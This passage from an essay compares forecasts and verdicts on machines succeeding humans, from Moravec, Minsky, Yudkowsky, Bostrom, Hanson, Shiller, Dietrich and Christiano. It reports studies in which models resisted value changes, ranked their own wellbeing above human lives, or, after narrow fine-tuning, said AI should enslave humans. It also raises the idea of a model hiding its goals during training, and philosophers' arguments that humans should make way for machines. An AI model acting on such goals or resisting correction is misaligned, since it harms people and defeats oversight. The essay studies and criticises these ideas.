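One objection is that a mind far wiser than ours would understand what is right and act on it, as Yudkowsky had believed in the 1990s. Bostrom gave several independent replies. If the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, a machine could hold every true moral belief and ignore them all. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire for something else might override those beliefs. A machine might also be superb at planning but lack whatever ability reveals moral truths.

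Bostrom distinguished intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense by borrowing a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wanted.

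This reply succeeds partly because Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly. A machine that can outplan everyone on Earth is just as dangerous if a critic insists that it isn't truly intelligent without moral insight. The critic would have to show that nobody can build such a planner without also giving it moral concern. That is hard to believe, since some clever people are ruthless.

The second objection is harder for Bostrom to answer. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher observed that Bostrom did not define final goals in his book, and seemed to assume that engineers could give a machine ones that were stable and overwhelming. Humans don't seem to have goals like that. Bostrom accepted that agents sometimes have reason to change even their final goals. An agent might truly adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it, or drop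 a goal that wasn't worth the resources needed to store it. People who decide to have a child often expect to come to love it for its own sake, even if they don't yet care much for children.

Danaher stressed that Bostrom needed only to claim that a machine *could* have such goals. That modest claim makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend but leaves a gap in the forecast. An agent has reason to guard its goals only if they are definite, so a system with muddled or shifting aims might never behave like the pi machine. This is not very comforting, because people could not rely on such a system's good aims either, and companies that want machines to finish long projects have reason to build ones that pursue a goal steadily.

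### Digital minds and the case for hurry

Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. He has since written more about what people might owe to machines. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), he and the researcher Carl Shulman considered digital minds that could gain far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. They compared giving all resources to humans, giving them all to these minds, and giving 99.99% to the minds and 0.01% to humans. The last option achieves nearly as much total well-being as giving the minds everything, and humans could still survive and be extremely rich because an economy of digital minds would be so large.

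Bostrom moved further from the usual human point of view in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He suggested that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", roughly the advanced civilisations or other powers that may exist beyond Earth. People might then have moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that respects those norms. He wrote that it may be "objectionable and unwise" to care only about the welfare of humans and other earthly beings, or to insist that our norms prevail at any cost.

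According to a summary in *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), Bostrom also argued that the cosmic host might prefer us to build superintelligence, which bears on whether to delay it. A critic replied in a companion post that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions, such as that alien civilisations want to expand and that advanced minds come to think alike. Nobody has observed any member of the host, so for now the idea is a reason for humility about our own norms but not a basis for deciding what to build.

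Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more down to earth. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence with Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. His simplest model runs as follows:

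1. Without superintelligence, a person alive today has on average about 40 more years to live.
2. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years.
3. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once.
4. Building it raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%.

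The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be about 33%. Average life expectancy is a strange guide at the extremes. With a 96% chance of immediate death, the average is 56 years, more than the baseline of 40, but few people would accept that bet for themselves. Bostrom also tried models in which additional years of life count for less and less, and still found that high risks are often worth accepting.

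When Bostrom added the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, the best delay was usually no more than a few years. It was longest when safety research progressed fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. Never launching was best only when the risk was extremely high and safety research made almost no progress. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

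Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, took the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and called that position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. But the calculation counts only people who are already alive, leaving out the later generations whose loss was the main reason for maxipok. Bostrom recalls in the paper that he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be right from an impersonal point of view if they made an existential disaster less likely. In a note posted with the paper online, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the impersonal side too, but had left it for future work that "might never get done". He also appears to have written a reply on LessWrong denying that the perspective of existing people is the one he would endorse all things considered.

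Bostrom had partly anticipated the argument for hurry in a footnote to the 2002 paper. He wrote that if a good future must include many of the people alive now, the 150,000 deaths a day at that time were already part of a possible existential disaster. He did not settle whether a good future must include them, but in 2026 he worked out what follows if it must.

The 2026 paper is weak evidence that Bostrom has moved closer to accepting machine successors, because the people who would gain from the gamble are living humans, and he set digital minds aside as too exotic for this analysis. The 2024 draft is better evidence. In 2002 he had allowed for worthy heirs that were not human, and by 2024 he was warning humans not to insist on having their own way, though he still did not argue that they should let machines replace them.

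## Did the two sides make the same forecast?

The two sides made nearly the same forecast about what machines could do. Moravec, Minsky, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all expected machines to overtake the best human minds and then keep improving without human help. None of them thought people could keep their place by remaining more useful than the machines. They disagreed about where the machines' goals would come from and how long people could correct them.

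Individual forecasts differed, but the dates do not separate the hopeful from the worried. Minsky gave the latest date. In the 1980s, the writer Stewart Brand asked him when machine intelligence would catch up with ours, and he answered "Between 100 and 500 years", according to Ireson-Paine's article *Consciousness is not a Window* for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. This is hard to reconcile with his 1961 remark that it might happen "within our lifetime".

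Yudkowsky's date was the earliest. In an early essay, which the blogger Papworth quotes, he estimated that computer speed would match the raw power of the brain in 2021. He assumed that each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, so the first doubling after machines take over the designing takes two years. The next takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the series ends in 2025. The sum is correct, but the forecast holds only if every doubling needs the same amount of thought, however hard the remaining problems become.

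Moravec and Bostrom also based their forecasts on computing power. Yudkowsky came to distrust the method, and subtitled *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* "The Trick That Never Works". In it, an imagined Moravec argues that supercomputers will perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, the speed the real Moravec had estimated for the whole brain in the 1980s. The real Moravec counted several such machines by the early 2000s, but human-level AI had not arrived. He could reply that robotics researchers never got to use them.

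The table compares the four forecasts. Yudkowsky's estimate of speed comes from a 2008 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, which lists his positions without arguing for them.

| | Moravec | Minsky | Yudkowsky | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of human-level machines | About 2040 | 100 to 500 years from the 1980s | 2021 for hardware equal to the brain (early essay) | Below 50% for superintelligence by 2033 (his view in 2008) |
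| Basis of the date | Computing power, scaled up from the retina | None given to Brand | Computing power and its doubling time | Computing power, plus about 15 years for neuroscience |
| Speed beyond human level | Decades on Earth, much faster in space | Trillions of years' worth of evolution in a few hundred years | A week to two years | Soon; faster chips alone could double its speed in 18 months |
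| One system or many | Many competing companies | One machine in most of his warnings | One | Either |
| Source of the machines' goals | Imitation of people, reward signals and built-in laws | People who do not know exactly what they want | Deliberate design, or accident if the builders lack insight | Almost any goal is possible |
| Period of human control | Decades, until robots in space outgrow their laws | No estimate, but mistakes may show too late | Ends when the machine can reliably improve itself | Until a machine no longer needs us, or competition wears control away |
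| Fate of humans | A comfortable retirement, then a takeover and perhaps life as simulations | They turn themselves into machines, if no accident comes first | Death, unless someone builds a friendly machine | Extinction, an empty future or a far better life |

Moravec's forecast is closer to Yudkowsky's than his good humour suggests. In *Superhumanism*, the 1995 *Wired* interview, he told Platt that when the machines in space returned to take the Earth, "the takeover will be swift and painless", because people would not understand what had happened to them. He gave his whole projection at least a 50 percent chance of coming true. Yudkowsky expects an equally swift end, but without a period of human retirement before it.

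Moravec relied on those intervening decades to correct mistakes. In his plan, people spend most of a century writing laws for robot companies and fixing the loopholes. Minsky told Brand that there would be "no time to iron out the bugs". He said an intelligence evolving that fast might fill the universe with styrofoam because it wrongly believed the cosmos needed a shock absorber. Minsky's later confidence that AI systems would go through plenty of testing depends on a slower pace than the one he described to Brand.

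### Sudden or gradual takeover

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would improve in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement. Both men thought that machines could transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one small project could get so far ahead of everyone else that it could do as it liked.

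Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that are good at improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that tools do improve each other in cycles, but these bursts usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

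Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help his team build even better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to a thousand computer professionals. It had nearly every advantage an UberTool could have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have saved it. Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and a large community of builders and users usually supplies them.

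Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world even though Engelbart's team had not. He attributed the difference to how much each success helps with the next, and how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. Engelbart's mouse made his colleagues a little more productive but did not change their brains, whereas a program that improves its own ability to improve would feed its gains back much more quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that Engelbart's example settles the matter, but it does not show that such a program would keep improving until it took over. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

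Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a race pulls ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when the first to reach a resource can hold it with little effort. It shrinks when competitors depend on each other for supplies, share technical standards or leak information. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations because information leaked more easily by then, and he expected this to continue. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and proposed others, including secure agreements to share the proceeds.

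In his summary of his own position, Yudkowsky used a calculation to show why he did not need to know the exact speed. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. He thought the range from a week to a century was narrow compared with everything a growing mind might have to compute, and that it would be odd for the process to take a length of time that people find convenient. He said his argument would still hold if the burst lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the world noticed the AI after one year, it would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years, though others doubted that everyone inside it would stay quiet when they disagreed about the machine's goals.

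They also differed over what made a winner dangerous. Hanson first called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe a machine's final goals and behaviour. He would call a mind more powerful than all others friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. He wanted its goals to come from what the whole human species would want on reflection, and hoped it might set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background. Hanson replied that however fair this was, many people would regard building an AI to take over the world as an act of war against them.

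History since 2008 fits Hanson's picture better. AI has advanced through the work of thousands of people at several rival companies, which stay fairly close to one another and copy each other's methods. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns a machine that does most of the work of improving itself, and a long, gradual approach to that point does not contradict it. He has since said that he expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until the machines kill everyone almost at once, which makes his forecast very hard to check in advance. Moravec's forecast is easier to check because it included dates.

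### Moravec's dates in 2026

Moravec's dates changed considerably before he settled on them. In 1974 he estimated the brain's power at a trillion operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could match it in ten years by connecting a million small computers. By the end of the 1970s he was allowing twenty years. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to 10 trillion operations and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it by 2020 or 2030. A decade later he put the requirement at 100 trillion, but computer prices were falling faster, and he forecast that a $1,000 machine would meet it by about 2030. The last two forecasts gave similar dates only because the faster fall in prices offset the higher requirement.

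| What Moravec forecast | When | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that find their way around cluttered buildings without markers | By 2000 | Several years late. The company SEEGRID was building such vehicles in 2004. |
| Single-purpose robots in many homes | By 2008 | On time. Robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002. |
| Universal robots that can repair cars, clean bathrooms and work in factories, depending on the program | 2010, later 2018 | Not in general use |
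| Universal robots that learn from their own successes and failures | 2020 | Learning works in laboratories and in some products, but no such household robot is in general use |
| Computing power equal to the brain in a home computer | Before 2030 | Roughly achieved. A graphics card launched in 2025 at $1,999 performs about 100 trillion simple operations a second. |

Moravec gave the dates for home robots and universal robots in frontwheeldrive's *Robots Rising*, an interview about his book *Robot*. He promised further books in 2008 and 2018 so that readers could check. The website Afflictor later called him conservative about robot vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal machines. Comparing his home computer to a graphics card is generous to him, because a graphics card does simple arithmetic in parallel and is far less flexible than the general-purpose machine he had in mind. Even so, his forecast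 for hardware was much better than his forecast for robots. One company, 1X, began taking orders for a humanoid home robot in October 2025, but it planned to have people operate the robot remotely for jobs it had not learned, which a universal robot was not supposed to need.

Moravec was wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. In a 1998 paper, he compared human abilities to a landscape slowly being covered by rising water. Arithmetic and memorising facts were lowlands that had flooded long before. Chess and theorem-proving were foothills that the water had just reached. The peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected the water to cover by about 2048. Machines learned to hold conversations sooner than he expected. Language models, programs trained to predict the next word in huge collections of text, can discuss almost any subject,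 write software and solve hard mathematical problems. Picking up unfamiliar objects in a messy kitchen remains much harder for a machine.

Moravec knew that physical skills were harder to give machines than reasoning. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, he recalled that in the late 1960s reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while robots that had to find and pick up blocks did worse than a six-month-old child. But he thought that full intelligence had to be built up from such physical skills, as it had been in animals. In replies to commentators on his 1998 paper (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 1998), he called it a "giant mistake" to expect intelligence from "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He was criticizing researchers who wrote rules of reasoning by hand. Yet training on text, which records mostly conscious thought, has produced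 the most capable systems so far.

He was right about what such a system would need. In the same reply, he wrote that intuition takes trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and language models use both. His 1998 paper predicted that factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would train the robots' programs and learn under careful human supervision. Companies now train language models in much this way. Robin Hanson, who commented on the paper, asked Moravec whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the biggest computer anyone had. If it depended on the median researcher's, Hanson argued, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The leading AI companies have since gone some way towards giving a few researchers supercomputers.

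### Do machines that learn from us share our values?

Moravec assumed that machines would pick up our values along with our skills. He told Platt that robots would learn everything they knew from us and that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours." Yet in the same interview he described a different mechanism for his second generation of robots, in which separate programs monitor the robot and send it internal signals of reward and punishment that "shape its character". A robot trained like this learns to pursue whatever those programs reward, which may differ from what its owners value. He also pictured a later robot explaining to its owner, "because it loves you", why something he wanted to do was a mistake. The robots in *With Folded Hands*, Minsky's example, start from much the same kindness.

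Yudkowsky's 2008 list contains the opposite assumption. He expected researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that could improve itself haphazardly. Each change would make it more capable, but some might accidentally alter its goals. Once it became clever enough to prevent further accidents, its goals would be fixed forever, including the mistakes. He thought a safe AI would need methods that could preserve its goals through a billion successive changes to itself. He added that testing could not guarantee that people had passed on their values correctly.

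In 1995 and 2008 nobody could test either assumption. Language models now provide some evidence, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. Companies then train them further to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, so their behaviour reflects those companies' choices as well as the text.

Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in AI models that nobody had deliberately put there. They described 500 possible outcomes, repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, and looked for a single scale of value that would explain the answers. The larger models chose more consistently, as if they had such a scale. Some of the values their choices implied were alarming. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered as though it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and it placed its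 own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models' answers also showed more opposition to having their values changed.

OpenAI probably did not want any of this, and few of the people who wrote the training text would endorse it. But the questions forced the model to choose between lives, which would produce some ranking even if the model would have called them equal when allowed to. The study shows that learning from people can leave odd patterns in a model's answers, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do with real lives at stake.

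Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested how firmly good behaviour was fixed in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics or the future of humanity. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

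On a selected set of these questions the new model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Two comparisons help to explain why:

- The researchers trained another copy of the model on secure code, and it did not become harmful.
- They trained a third copy on the same insecure code, but now the user asked for it for a class on computer security. That copy did not become harmful either.

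So the apparent intention behind the flawed code made a difference, not just the code itself. In January 2026, *Nature* published a version of the study in which some models gave harmful answers in as many as half of cases.

Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that one pattern of activity inside the model did most to control the bad behaviour. The passages that triggered this pattern in the original training text included many quotations from morally dubious characters. The model had apparently learned from human writing to imitate villains as well as decent people, and narrow training was enough to make it act like a villain. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples made it behave well again.

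Moravec could find encouragement here. The original GPT-4o gave none of the harmful answers, and the retrained version behaved recognisably like a human villain and was easy to correct. He could argue that a machine that has learned from us has human decency to return to. Minsky might have noticed that the researchers asked only for code and got a model that behaved like a would-be tyrant, the kind of accident he had warned about. Yudkowsky could answer that a model that turns cruel after 6,000 examples of insecure code had never adopted our values and had only learned to act like someone who holds them. Bostrom could point out that the model kept most of its abilities while its apparent goals changed, much as the orthogonality thesis allows.

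None of these readings is absurd, and the experiments don't show which is right for much stronger machines. They recorded models' answers to questions, and a system that pursues a plan over months may have goals that no questionnaire would reveal. The researchers could also retrain their models at any time. A model that understood the purpose of the training might hide its goals to keep them. The resistance that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though those models only stated a preference and had no means of acting on it.

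Greater intelligence might help, because a stronger model should understand better what people mean, but the failures in these studies did not come from misunderstanding. The model trained on insecure code could presumably still have explained why its answers were cruel. Whether a system cares about what it understands depends on its training, and nobody has yet trained one that can redesign itself as Moravec and Yudkowsky both imagined.

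## If the forecasts agree, what makes the verdicts opposite?

The verdicts are opposite because a forecast of machine succession doesn't settle whether it would be good. Anyone who welcomes it needs further premises about what the machines will be like and what matters. Written out, the case for welcome has four premises:

1. Machines will displace us as the beings that direct the future.
2. They will carry on what we value, so their future will contain the things that make ours worth having.
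3. Value counts the same in any kind of being. A good life is worth as much in a machine as in a human.
4. The loss to people now alive does not outweigh the gain.

Moravec thought that machines would learn our values from us, that a mind could run on any suitable hardware, and that a pension, or later a place in a simulation, would make up for what people lost. Yudkowsky and Bostrom agree with him that machines are likely to overtake us and that a machine's life could matter as much as a human's. But they doubt that machines will carry on what we value unless engineers make sure of it.

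Weizenbaum's complaint is an objection to premise 3. If a human being is more than an information-processing machine, a machine can't acquire a person's worth just by doing the same processing. Other humanists could grant that a machine's life has full value and still reject premise 4, because they think nobody may replace living people with better ones.

Vinge and Minsky hoped people could avoid the choice by merging with machines. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that this won't happen by default. Surgeons could already implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants that, and a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand. A deeper merger would rewire so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess programs could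 beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for merged minds to end before the technology to merge exists. But chess is only about winning, and people might merge to keep a say in the future without being the best at anything. If Bostrom was right about competition, however, they would not keep that say for long.

### A worked example with invented numbers

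The numbers here are invented and only show how the premises work together. Suppose that:

- A future that humans direct is worth 100.
- A future directed by machines that carry on what we value is worth 300, because they live longer and use resources better.
- A future directed by machines that carry on nothing we value is worth 0.
- Displacement costs people now alive 20 in either case.
- If people build the machines, the chance of displacement is 80%. If they hold back, it is zero.

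Let *p* be the chance that the successors carry on what we value. Building the machines is then worth

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (*p* × 300 − 20) = 4 + 240*p*

and holding back is worth 100.

| Chance that successors carry on what we value (*p*) | Building, if machine lives count fully | Building, if machine lives count for nothing | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 4 | 100 |
| 30% | 76 | 4 | 100 |
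| 40% | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| 70% | 172 | 4 | 100 |
| 90% | 220 | 4 | 100 |

If machine lives count fully, the verdict reverses when *p* is 40%. Moravec would put *p* well above that and Yudkowsky far below, so they could reach opposite verdicts even if they agreed on every other number.

They would gain nothing by arguing about the 80% chance of displacement. If displacement doesn't happen, the future is worth 100 whether or not people built the machines, so only the cases where it does happen affect the comparison. A higher chance of displacement makes the gain or loss bigger but doesn't change the 40% threshold.

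Someone who rejects premise 3 completely gives a machine's life no value, so building is worth 4 even if the successors are certain to be wonderful, and the verdict never reverses. Someone who gives machine lives half the weight of human ones would favour building once *p* passes 80%. If the weight is below 40%, no value of *p* is high enough to favour building.

The least realistic number is the zero risk from holding back. Moravec would have rejected it, since he thought nobody could stop the succession. But if the chance of displacement is 80% whatever people do, they can influence only *p*, and each ten-point increase in it is worth 24. So believing that succession was inevitable gave him a strong reason to work on what the machines would value.

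The calculation also assumes that a large enough gain can make up for any loss. People who reject premise 4 dispute exactly that.

### Shiller's duty to future generations

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argued that once we can make artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them. His argument runs as follows:

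1. It is wrong to gain a little for ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who will be born.
2. If that is wrong, we should also make small sacrifices that greatly improve the lives of future generations.
3. Humans need land, energy and materials that artificial creatures could turn into much better lives.
4. So we should leave the future to the artificial creatures, provided that doing so costs us comparatively little.

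The words about who will be born address a well-known puzzle. If we waste resources now, different couples meet and different children are born, so nobody in the future can complain that our waste made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. Most people still think the waste is wrong. Shiller concluded that our duty must concern how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. He saw no reason why such a duty should forbid making the future worse but not require us to make it better. He added that nearly every policy with large effects on the far future does some harm, so we could hardly do anything if harms counted and benefits didn't.

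Shiller assumed that engineers will be able to give artificial minds every trait that matters morally, and that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. He thought ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires came from evolution and that we didn't have to pass them on. In effect, he took for granted that machines would carry on what we value. He found "something selfish" in the fear that we might not survive machines smarter than ourselves. That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who also fears that nothing worth having will come after us. Yudkowsky could accept most of Shiller's paper and still object that it assumes the problem he worries about has been solved.

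Shiller answered several objections. If struggle gives life its meaning, he argued, designers could include as much of it as is good for a creature, and evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount. He thought creating new creatures would probably be easier than improving humans, whose bodies were never made for repair. He also thought artificial creatures could be more varied than humans, and he allowed that "a token number" of people could remain if the species has value in itself.

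This last concession weakens the case for extinction because, as Bostrom and Shulman calculated, a tiny share of resources could keep humans comfortable. An argument about using resources well therefore supports giving most of them to the machines, but it gives almost no reason against leaving alive some people who want to live.

Shiller also thought it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals. This follows if only the quality of lives matters, and some readers will take it as a reason to doubt that premise. He knew critics might reason this way and named three grounds for rejecting his argument. Critics could deny that we can make artificial minds or know that we have made them, argue that our value is hard to replace, or argue that we owe little to future generations.

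Shiller compared attachment to one's species to bias about sex or race, but he did not show that this comparison fits better than one to attachment to family. People usually think that parents may favour their own children over strangers who would benefit more from the same money. If attachment to one's species is similar, people could accept that machine lives are just as valuable and still decline to give up their own future for them.

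### Dietrich's better robots

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, reached the same conclusion in *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2011), but he cared more about how humans behave than about how well they live. He argued that we have a duty to become more moral, because falling short means harming others, and that evolution limits how moral we can become. Natural selection favoured people who put their kin and tribe first and who mated by any means that worked, and he traced child abuse, racism and rape to these preferences. Because machines would have no such past, he argued that we should build them to keep what is good in us, such as art and science, and then "exit, stage left".

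His evolutionary explanations are controversial, especially the one for rape. Even if they were all correct, they would not show that humans are near their moral limit. By his own account, whole societies regarded slavery as decent 150 years ago, and now it is illegal everywhere, although people still practise it. Human genes have barely changed in that time, so laws and education evidently did much of what he thought only new beings could do.

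Dietrich agreed with Bostrom that intelligence alone does not make anyone good, and pointed out that there are plenty of intelligent evil people. Moral machines would also need sympathy, which he thought was easier to provide than it sounds:

- Humans are intelligent machines and are conscious, so a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious too. Engineers get consciousness "for free".
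- A person becomes moral by realising that others matter as one does oneself. He called this the Copernican turn, because it removes the self from the centre.
- Sympathy comes with that realisation. A machine that made the turn would apply it to everyone at once, without taking thousands of years to see that slavery is wrong.

The first step generalises from brains to every possible design. Dietrich also counted other animals as conscious, but their brains evolved too, and a machine might be intelligent in a different way. The last two steps describe a moral machine without explaining how to build one. A clever machine could understand that others have hopes and fears and still not care. Dietrich relied on sympathy to make it care, but he also treated sympathy as a result of caring, so sympathy can't explain where the caring comes from.

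Dietrich concluded that the machines would be our moral superiors and so "wouldn't kill us". This follows from his definition of moral, so it isn't evidence about the machines people will actually build. It also makes our extinction harder to justify. If machines this good were looking after the planet, they could prevent most of the harm we do, and our extinction would add little. He thought that our continued existence would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental", but a life that is pointless for the planet can still be worth a great deal to the person living it. In *After the Humans are Gone* he went further and wrote that building intelligent machines and then bringing about our own extinction would be the best thing that could happen to humans as well as to the rest of life on Earth.

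### How much can change before the value goes?

Yudkowsky made the opposite assumption about premise 2 in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that a future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it had "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", meaning our values and the standards by which we revise them. He asked readers to imagine a mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. That future would be a waste, even though the mind had used almost all our values to choose the experience.

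This example depends on a single powerful mind that settles on one best result and reproduces it everywhere. In a civilisation of many minds with messy aims, one missing value would do less damage, because some minds could supply what others lacked. Yudkowsky expected one mind to take control, so his forecast supports his claim about value. Someone who expects many rival systems has less reason to think every small omission would be fatal, but would still have to worry about the competition Bostrom described.

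One commenter on the essay argued that evolved creatures must value their own protection, because evolution cannot work on anything indestructible. The commenter granted that a designed being could have paperclip values. The argument may be comforting about aliens, but it does not help with AI, because people design it.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Robin Hanson objected that even without AI, later generations would probably become more powerful than us and stop sharing our aims. If change came fast enough, we would come into conflict with them in our own lifetimes. He saw three main differences between this and a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI. First, the AI's makers would use metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, which he doubted could matter much. Second, the change would be much faster, which he found implausible. Third, a single AI would be less likely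 than a whole world of successors to respect the property of obsolete humans.

Hanson used Moravec's phrase in the title of *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He argued that recent progress had awakened an old fear of strangers, so people compared future AIs to invading aliens. But he wrote that the AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them for being strange is a "huge evolutionary mistake".

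The fact that evolution favours something is no reason to want it. People who use contraception defy natural selection and are usually right to. The word "descendants" is also too broad, since it would include the machine in Minsky's Riemann example. Hanson's point about parenting is weak as well. A child's opinions may appal its grandparents, but it inherits a brain much like theirs and needs food, company and affection as they did, whereas an AI inherits only what its training gives it.

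Still, he was right that anyone who calls machine succession a catastrophe merely because the successors would disagree with us would have to say the same about most of history. Yudkowsky can avoid this because he accepts change that people's own standards would endorse on reflection. Many people in the past would have hated the present, but some of them might have come to accept it if they had lived through the arguments that led to it. Whether an AI's values had changed in that way or just gone wrong would depend on the details, and calling the AI a child or an alien wouldn't settle it.

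In a 2018 post, which *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* later analysed, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether an AI can suffer, so that we shouldn't mistreat it, and the second is whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted. A conscious AI might deserve our compassion and still want a universe that we would have no reason to create. He thought people who compare AI to children tend to miss this, and that comparing it to a corporation would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo, for example, could spread through the galaxies maximising some strange version of profit. He also warned that companies will be able to build AI systems so good at seeming sympathetic that anyone who doubts them looks like a monster. But he acknowledged the opposite danger, that humans can be terrible to creatures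 that deserve better.

He counted a successor as good only if he would prefer giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the successor must be worth more than 0.9.

Some unaligned AIs might be good successors. Christiano imagined simulating the Earth, running evolution until a civilisation almost as advanced as ours appeared, and then handing over our world to it. Its people would come from much the same process as we did, and the golden rule suggests treating them as we would want them to treat us. We could even test whether they would hand over their own world in our position, so that generous civilisations helped only one another. He called the scheme implausible and expected many readers to find it insane. The thought experiment still shows that a successor need not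 take orders from us to be worth having. But these people would be worth having largely because evolution had made them social beings like us, so the example gives little reason to expect the same of a system trained to maximise something else.

Christiano said that if he had to guess, unaligned successors might recover 25% of the value we would lose by failing to build an aligned AI, but that more thought could take his estimate down to 0% or above 90%. If these were values of *p* in the example above, they would fall on both sides of the line.

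*Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged the usual assumption that humans would do better than unaligned AIs. It argued that such AIs might be more conscious than we are, and that few humans try to maximise anyone's welfare but their own. A critic replied in the comments that people who reflect a great deal would probably become more altruistic, so a human future could be better than present behaviour suggests. The critic had other reasons to expect less from unaligned AI, but admitted that none made a "clear and strong case". Premise 2 is therefore unsettled, which is a reason to find out more before doing anything irreversible.

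### Is the machine's fault that it wants power?

In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found an awkward symmetry between humans and dangerous AIs in Yudkowsky's view. If instrumental convergence holds, as Yudkowsky believes, nearly any capable mind will want power, so a dangerous AI is bad because it wants power for paperclips, while we want it for happy people. Calling the AI greedy or domineering may then mean, as Carlsmith put it, "lobbing insults at the AI that apply to yourself".

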